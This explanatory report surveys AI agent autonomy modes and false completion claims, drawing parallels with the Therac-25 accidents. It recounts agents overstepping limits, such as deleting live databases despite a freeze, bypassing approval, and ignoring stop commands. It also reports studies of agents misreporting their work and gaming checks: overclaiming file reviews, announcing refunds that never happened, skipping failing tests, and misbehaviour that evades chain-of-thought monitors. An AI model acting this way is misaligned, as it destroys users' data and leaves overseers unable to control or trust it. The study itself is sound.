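Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with her to reproduce the fault, and they found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. If she changed the mode quickly enough, the part of the program that set the beam did not register the change, but another part did and moved the turntable to match the new mode. The program appears not to have checked that the beam setting and the turntable position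 agreed.

The operator knew which mode she had chosen, and the screen showed it. But some of the machine's settings were for electrons and others for X-rays, so it was not properly in either mode. This was therefore not an ordinary mode error. The word "verified" gave no protection, because it meant only that the settings made by hand in the treatment room matched the ones entered at the keyboard. After early operators complained about typing everything twice, AECL let them copy the settings across with the return key, so the machine could end up checking the treatment-room settings against copies of those same settings.

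Pressing "P" was normal practice, though it looks reckless now. At another clinic, a therapist reported that on some days the machine stopped about 40 times for apparent underdoses. One operator involved in an overdose had heard about so many safety mechanisms from her instructors that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator restarted a treatment four times, and the display read "no dose" each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

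After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press it from five to three. The change the regulators wanted would probably have spared the first Tyler patient his second burst of radiation, but it would not have saved the second patient, who died after a single burst.

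Better messages would not have been enough either, as the Therac-20 shows. This older machine had the same programming error, and students at the University of Chicago repeatedly triggered it by editing in unusual ways. The error only blew fuses, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on. AECL had left most such hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any one bug and put more weight on the decision to make the machine's safety depend on its software.

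### The autonomy modes of AI agents

Coding agents commonly let the user decide how much the agent may do without asking. The settings' names differ between products, but three settings cover most of the range. Suppose a user types "clear out the old log files".

| Setting | What the agent does next | What "Done" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | Lists the files it proposes to delete | The plan is ready and every file is still there |
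| Ask before acting | Requests permission to delete them | The files that the user approved are gone |
| Act without asking | Deletes them and reports back | Whatever the agent judged to be an old log file is gone |

The same instruction has different consequences in each row, just as the same digits did on the A320's display. The settings can also overlap. A user may allow some kinds of action in advance but not others, so the agent asks before one command but not the next. If an approval carries over to later tasks, an agent that used to ask will act without asking, even though the user hasn't changed the setting since.

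*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure, with some incidents belonging to several types. In 453 incidents, a person was involved at each step, as when someone chats with an assistant. In the other 242, the system worked on its own between the points where a person took part. All 12 types occurred in both groups.

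One type, "limited visibility", accounts for 38 incidents in which people could not tell what a system was doing, had done or was about to do. In one, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only when the employee told them.

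Users also misjudged what a system was allowed to do. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. He had thought of the task as a search, but the agent could also make purchases. Wang and colleagues classify such cases as "boundary violation", their largest type, with 261 incidents.

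That number includes incidents in which nobody misunderstood a mode, such as one where an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. It also combines cases where users didn't know what a system could reach with cases where a system did more than anyone had asked. Only 91 of the 261 incidents involved a system working largely on its own. The databases collect publicly reported failures, so the counts don't measure how common a failure is among all users. The figure for limited visibility could easily be too low, because incident reports often leave out what the user could see at the time.

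The same records seldom show what the user believed. Plum and Shi illustrate the difficulty with a driver who texts while the car is only assisting with the steering. The driver may think the car is driving itself, or may know it isn't and text anyway. The driver is confused about the mode only in the first case. Similarly, a person who leaves an agent to act without asking for approval may have forgotten the setting, or may have decided that giving approvals wasn't worth the trouble.

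### Regretting an action one asked for

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied twenty computer science undergraduates using OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Nearly all knew chatbots well, but none had used an agent this broad. Each student used it for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which file to submit for a course. After each task, they rated the agent on several five-point scales.

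The students trusted the agent least with the email, giving it an average trust rating of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. When asked how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, they gave an average rating of 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the message without showing it to them, although most thought the message was adequate or good.

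The researchers call this "delegation regret" and distinguish it from the surprises that Sarter and Woods studied, in which pilots didn't understand what the automation had done or why. The students knew that the agent had sent an email, but wished it had asked first.

The distinction is useful, but the study doesn't separate the two cleanly. The task was to draft *and send* an email, so the agent was following its instructions. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Students like this one probably thought they were using an agent that asks before acting. If so, they were wrong about the mode and found out only after the email was sent. The schedule task gave clearer examples of surprise. Eight students didn't expect the agent to write a new file to their folder, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned doing so.

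The students' ratings give little sign that they anticipated the problem. They rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do, and the score for the email was not significantly lower than for the other tasks. With 20 students and one question per topic, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the pilots in the simulator also discovered what they didn't know only when the situation arose.

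Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than simply when the stakes are high. Their high-stakes comparison, the submission check, drew little demand for approval. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could still check, so the tasks also differ in whether the agent advised or acted. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't show which difference matters most. The documents were also invented and the email account was a test account, so no real professor received anything.

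### When an agent leaves its mode

The comparison with cockpits is limited because an autopilot's mode is the rule its software follows. Once pilots know that the autopilot is holding a vertical speed, they know what it will try to do. The remaining difficulty is noticing when the mode changes, so research on mode awareness has concentrated on displays and training.

The surrounding software may enforce an agent's mode by withholding the tools for editing and deleting, so that an agent that is supposed only to plan can't do anything else. But the mode may also be only a sentence in the agent's instructions, telling it to advise and not to act. In July 2025, a company founder put Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to change nothing. The agent deleted his company's live database anyway, then reported that it had done so without permission. The founder already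 knew which mode he had put the agent in, so a clearer label on his screen would have given him no new information. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions, and that the prohibition doesn't physically prevent the agent from doing anything.

Restrictions in software are stronger, but they can allow more than the overseer thinks. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live systems. Its coding agent, Kiro, inherited the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it a bug and could bypass that requirement. It deleted and recreated part of the system, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another incident, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when it used an access key that someone had issued for managing web domains. The key also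 allowed it to delete live data, and the agent erased a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Overseers also cannot always correct the mode once they see that it is wrong. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, through the same channel as every other instruction, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages.

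The Therac-25 is a closer precedent than the cockpit, since its screen also showed a mode that the machine was not properly in. But Hager could reproduce that fault at will once he had learned the key sequence, whereas an agent that ignores a freeze once may respect it the next time. A series of successful trials therefore shows, at best, that violations are rare. The remedy that worked on the Therac-20, circuits that blocked the beam whatever the software did, still applies. An overseer who sees "planning only" on the screen needs to check whether the agent still has any means of deleting files or sending messages.

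## What does it show when an agent reports that a task is complete?

A mode label describes what an agent may do next, but after a run the overseer usually has only a closing message about what the agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, although the airline's database has no record of it. If the agent had reported only that the request was "complete", the message could have meant at least five things.

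| What "complete" could mean | What would establish it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped | The run has ended | The agent gave up or ran out of time |
| The agent took the steps | Its record shows a call to the refund system | The refund system rejected the call |
| The checks passed | A recorded check on the final state, with its result | The check looked only at the format of the request |
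| The environment changed as asked | The database holds a refund of the right amount for the right booking | The customer really needed a seat on another flight |
| The user's need is met | The customer agrees that the matter is settled | A problem that the customer discovers later |

An agent can satisfy a lower row of this table without satisfying the rows above it. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated household agent that turns on a lamp as asked and then keeps moving around because it doesn't recognise that the task is over. They score reaching the goal separately from then reporting the result correctly. Two of the models they tested, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the goal in about 40% of 1,000 episodes. Doubao both reached the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, while InternVL did so in only 17.4%.

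Most research on false completion claims concerns the three middle rows, because records, test results and databases can settle them. Usually only the user can judge the last row.

### Claims about the steps taken

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and correct. The agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report to back this up, but it had opened only 11.

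The story is second-hand, but researchers have reproduced the behaviour many times under controlled conditions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents overclaim, meaning that they report work their own records show they did not do. The test has five file-review tasks, and the researchers planted defects in each.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
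|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including storage of full payment-card numbers |
| Security review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4, including a function that checks permission only for the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
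| Planning a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The researchers did not break any tools or press the agents to claim success. Every set of files fitted within each proprietary model's context window, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

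The researchers counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A single such line printed by a search counted, and so did one read by a subagent, which is an agent that the first one starts and directs. A file's name in a directory listing did not count. This standard is lenient, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

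Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The researchers call an incomplete run misleading if the agent claimed a full review or did not mention the gap, and 80.4% of incomplete runs met this definition. Models differed in how they misled the reader.

| Model | Runs that left files untouched | Of those: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
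|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
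| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The explicit false claims are stronger evidence than the omissions. An agent may sensibly search for likely problems instead of reading everything, and a one-page brief arguably need not list what the agent skipped. But the instructions asked about scope, so an agent that didn't mention the gap did not fully answer the question.

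Agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and touched every file in only 366. Even if they claimed a full review in all 366, more than half of the full-review claims in the experiment were false. The claim was also a poor guide to how much an agent had read, since agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made it about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

The false claims also concealed failures. In runs where agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed in runs where they touched every file. These figures combine tasks of different difficulty, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files. But agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the evidence, and 1.8% when some or all of it was missing. Agents missed the most defects, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted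 a gap, but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents or forbade it. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, so overseers would be better off with it overall. But when a review was incomplete, its report was less likely to reveal the gap, as the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

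These rates don't apply to agent work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

### Claims about the result

An agent can take every step it reports and still fail to change the environment as the user asked. A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows that it is not. Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the state the task required. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and failed 1,730 of the tasks.

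In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of the failures were false successes, compared with only 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer could check the state independently, whereas in the other tasks only the agent could. A customer who can see that their phone still doesn't work can object before the conversation ends, which would probably prevent many false successes. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, because it rests on one type of task with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks may differ from the others in other ways.

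Advani used phrases such as "has been processed" and "I cannot" to sort the closing messages automatically. A human reviewer checked a sample of 200 and agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. About a fifth of all failures were too ambiguous to classify.

These percentages describe only failed runs. As in the earlier example of 100 runs, the overseer needs to know what share of completion claims are false. Suppose that a fraction q of runs fail, and that agents claim success in a fraction a of failed runs and a fraction b of successful ones. The share of claims that are false is then

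qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

In the airline tasks, agents failed in about 22% of runs (q) and claimed success after 45% of those failures (a). If they also claimed success after every successful run (b = 1), about 11% of their success claims were false. The same calculation gives about 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. These shares would be higher if agents sometimes succeeded without claiming it. A completion claim was therefore much more informative in these conversations than a claim of full review was in OverclaimBench, mainly because the agents usually succeeded.

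*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar data on newer models. Agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by calling a "done" function and stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the outcome.

| Agent | Failed attempts (of 75) | Success claims | False success claims |
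|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 20 | 57 | 3 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own software | 38 | 49 | 13 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 41 | 11 (27%) |

Astra's claims were more reliable because it failed less often and admitted a larger share of its failures. It admitted 14 of 20, whereas Opus 5 admitted 14 of 38 in one set-up and 12 of 41 in the other. In many of the failures that were not admitted, the agent made no claim because it reached a limit on time or tool calls. In Claude Code, Opus 5 ended 21 attempts without a claim, and 18 of those had failed.

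A completion signal can also carry no information about the result. Advani examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as email and payments, then write "success" or "fail" to a status field. Agents built to two of the four designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but this fault in the status field did not depend on the models' ability.

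In the formula, both a and b equal 1 for these two designs, so the share of false claims is q, the failure rate among runs that finished. An overseer who read "success" could tell that the agent had finished, because runs that stopped midway left the field blank, but learned nothing about the result. The valve light at Three Mile Island was similarly limited. The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but in failed runs with a recorded status they still wrote "success" 75.8% of the time.

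### Claims in everyday work reports

Real coding work rarely comes with a hidden program that checks the outcome, so Yang and colleagues compared agents' reports with the records of the work. In the sample mentioned earlier, 37.24% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those 162 reports contained more than one.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, they sorted 339 claims from their separate collection of challenged reports into four categories. A few claims belonged to more than one.

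| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, but the directory showed 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised complete results, but the search page still asked for 100 |
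| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without evidence that singled it out |

Agents overstated success in three ways. In 110 claims, the agent had left out part of the work or missed a remaining instance of the problem. In 71, the program failed under a condition the agent had promised it would handle. In the other 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

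For example, one agent added commands to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code had discarded every command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had wrongly inferred that its change worked. In terms of the five meanings of "complete", it had taken the steps but had not changed the environment as the user wanted.

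The category shares are based only on errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why something broke, so the true share of faulty explanations is probably higher than 12.4%.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). A minority of long cases raised the averages. The times exclude the gaps when users were reading, thinking and typing, so they understate how long users spent. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions, though some of this was probably frustration with the faulty software itself.

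### Checking a completion claim with another AI

Overseers could ask a second model to check the agent's claim. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service conversations, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. The best score was 0.64, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. A judge given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did no better.

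Confident closing language misled the judges. Whatever the real outcome, they rated conversations with words such as "successfully" as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that falsely announced a refund therefore looked better to them than one that admitted it couldn't provide one. But the closing message can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge improved only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed it.

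A much simpler program, which Advani trained on the words and phrases in conversations with known outcomes, did better. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the flagged conversations were false alarms, so a person would still have to review them. The program also performed much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, because it relied on how false successes tend to be worded in one setting and did not check whether the refund existed.

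Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector with the newer GPT-6 Astra. It breaks the agent's report into separate claims, looks for evidence for each one in the record of the agent's work, and returns a verdict with its reasons. The four categories of unfaithful claim guide what it looks for. The researchers compared it with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

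| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for unfaithful claims and another for faithful ones, then averages the two. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, but the baseline did not.

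FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, which is what the command normally does. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterward.

These results are compatible with Advani's because the tasks and models differed. Advani's older judges had to determine whether the agent had reached the required state, while FaithDetector had to check whether the records supported the report, which it could do by comparing two texts. If an agent claims that a program works on the live server but never tested it there, FaithDetector can flag the claim as unsupported but can't determine whether it's true. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the four categories, because the baseline also lacked FaithDetector's other instructions.

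### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes a test of how often models make misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, such as claiming to have completed actions or checks that they had not. GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra when both models ran at their highest reasoning setting. In a second test, the model received a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave out that the tool was unavailable.

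These ratios suggest a real improvement, but an overseer can't use them to estimate how often Astra will make a false report. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they were likely to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to discourage this kind of deception.

OpenAI also simulated how the two models would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. This category includes overclaiming success but also other faults, so neither figure is a rate of false completion claims. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and OpenAI found that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to show it. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour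 that the monitor missed.

Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. An overseer who is told that a task is complete therefore can't assume that the agent reporting it has seen the evidence.

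Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions from the company deploying it to assert things it knows to be false. This is different from falsely claiming without prompting that a task is complete, but it could lead to a false completion claim if the company instructed the agent always to report success.

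### Why agents make false completion claims

An agent that falsely reports a full review has skipped part of the work and failed to disclose it. Some proposed explanations cover only the skipped work. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, told Nolan that developers train models to avoid using too much computing power. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, said that developers push models to be concise because long answers are expensive, and that too much of this pressure leads models to do less than users asked. Saving effort would explain why an agent opens 11 files instead of 80, but not why it reports opening all 80, since an accurate report would take no more effort.

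Training may have encouraged the false report by rewarding apparent success. If a grader sees only the final message, a convincing claim of full coverage may score higher than an honest account of partial work. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. To fix this, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. But the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Perhaps they learned to admit that a task was impossible, but not that they had skipped part of a tedious one.

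A variant of this explanation works even if the grader never rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer tasks. OverclaimBench suggests both versions but tests neither. The clearest example of the incentive to claim success comes from a different kind of system, Qwen-AgentWorld, which Yang and colleagues cite. This model learned to simulate the results of agents' actions, and it began adding assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate.

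Some agents may instead lose track of what they have achieved. This is plausible for the simulated robots, which had to judge the outcome from camera images and other sensor data. It also explains why some of the household agents that Chen and colleagues tested reached the goal and never reported it, which a reward for apparent success would not explain. Telling agents whether each action had worked helped them reach the goal more often, but it improved final reports only for models whose reports already tended to match the actual state.

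Poor tracking alone might be expected to produce errors in both directions. Across the three robot set-ups in the table above, agents wrongly claimed success 27 times and wrongly claimed failure only twice. This imbalance looks like a bias towards claiming success, but it could also result from when agents stop. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed can keep working and may discover its mistake, whereas one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded will stop and report.

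Poor tracking is a weaker explanation for the OverclaimBench results, because an agent working alone had a record of every file it had opened in the text available to it, though it might have failed to use that record. Poor tracking is a more plausible explanation when subagents are involved, since the main agent may see only their summaries.

A third possibility is that agents write careless summaries, describing what a job of this kind normally involves instead of what happened. OverclaimBench gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve it. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The miscounted list of pending tasks also looks more like carelessness than an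 attempt to seem finished, because the agent had created the new files and gained nothing obvious from the wrong total.

Most of the errors that Yang and colleagues collected exaggerate success, which carelessness alone doesn't easily explain. But users have more reason to challenge a report that claims too much than one that claims too little, so the collection would contain mostly exaggerations even if agents erred equally in both directions.

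More than one of these causes could operate in the same agent. An experiment could help separate them by giving an agent, just before it writes its report, an accurate list of the files it has and has not opened. If false claims of full review then mostly disappeared, poor tracking or carelessness would be the likelier cause, and ordinary software could supply such a list. If the agent still claimed a full review despite the list, the case for blaming the training rewards would be much stronger.

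## Why do people accept a completion report that is wrong?

People may accept a wrong completion report because they read too much into accurate check results. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), an agent's code was sometimes faulty even though it had passed the available checks. Participants who relied on those results were right that the code had passed, but passing did not show that the code was correct.

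The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who recalled accepting plausible work without evaluating it closely. One said that once the system was doing a good job, "I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

### An experiment with silent defects

The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, such as totalling members' bills or building a waiting list. They asked the agent to write a function, and it put the code straight into their file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or reopen the task description. The code had to pass a set of hidden checks before they could hand it in. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

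Participants did two rounds of three tasks, in an order that varied between participants. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task and visibly failed the checks in another. In the third, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. After the first round, participants saw how well their three solutions had done.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They submitted the other 43 solutions with the defect still there, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed very little about whether the defect was fixed.

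The time participants spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Participants also had some sense of how thoroughly they had checked, but they were much worse at judging whether the checking had worked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

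Other programmers have shown similar overconfidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. If each judgement is treated as accepting or rejecting an assertion, d′ is about 0.6, which means they were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones. Developers use assertions to check code, so an overseer who asks an agent to write the checks still has to judge whether they are good.

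### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did some further checking after the pass result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each check got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
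| Tested a risk specific to the task, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The billing task shows why a generic check was so often useless. The function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them too. Suppose a participant tried three examples:

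| Example | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

Only the third example reveals the defect. A participant who ran just the first two would have done some real testing without learning anything about refunds. Even those who ran the third had to notice that $40 was wrong.

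A test that reveals the fault takes seconds to type, but thinking of it is harder, because it means going back to the requirements and asking which ones the code might have mishandled. Some participants left that to the agent too. One copied in the instructions and asked it to "handle edge cases". But another, working on a function that merged duplicate class tags, noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tested mixed case, and found the fault.

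Participants caught the billing defect in 9 of 12 tasks, the best result of the six. They did worst on a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room, catching the defect in 1 of 12. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. A common programming exercise merges time slots that touch, which may be why the faulty line looked right. Average confidence was still 4.08 on this task, compared with 4.50 for billing.

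Catch rates varied so widely between defects that the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which ones the researchers planted. Self-described beginners caught 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the catch rate.

### The effect of seeing a failure

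Participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether that round's visible failure came before or after, so watching the agent fail did not seem to make them check more carefully overall. But timing seemed to matter when the visible failure came first. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

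Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people check more carefully and that a single success can make them less careful again. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people contributed to the 9.1% figure. If the extra alertness had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about 40%, the rate among participants who had not yet seen a failure in that round, but it fell far below that. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, though with so few people, chance could still plausibly explain part of it.

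More data support the improvement between rounds. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. They recognised the defect in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6% in the first round. After learning that a solution they thought was good had failed, one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Every participant received the feedback, so there was no comparison group, and practice may also have helped.

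The first-round figure is therefore the better guide to overseers who have no particular reason to be suspicious. It's still rough, since the tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Developers working on their own projects know the code better but have far more of it to check.

Participants knew from the start that the checks were only basic, but most still missed the first silent defect. Similarly, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people used its diagnostic advice. When people learn that work they approved was wrong, that is more specific than a general warning and probably harder to dismiss.

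### What users report, and what they may never notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that people had met in ordinary use. They collected 163,487 posts published in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts describing an agent that carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 categories across seven groups.

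| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on after progress has stopped |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Taking a consequential action without asking |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should |
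| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing other customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Marking failing tests to be skipped |

False reports of work fall mainly under the category of misrepresentation. In one case, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed. Each failure's share of the posts doesn't show how common it is in practice, because people tend to post about what annoys or surprises them and can't post about what they never noticed.

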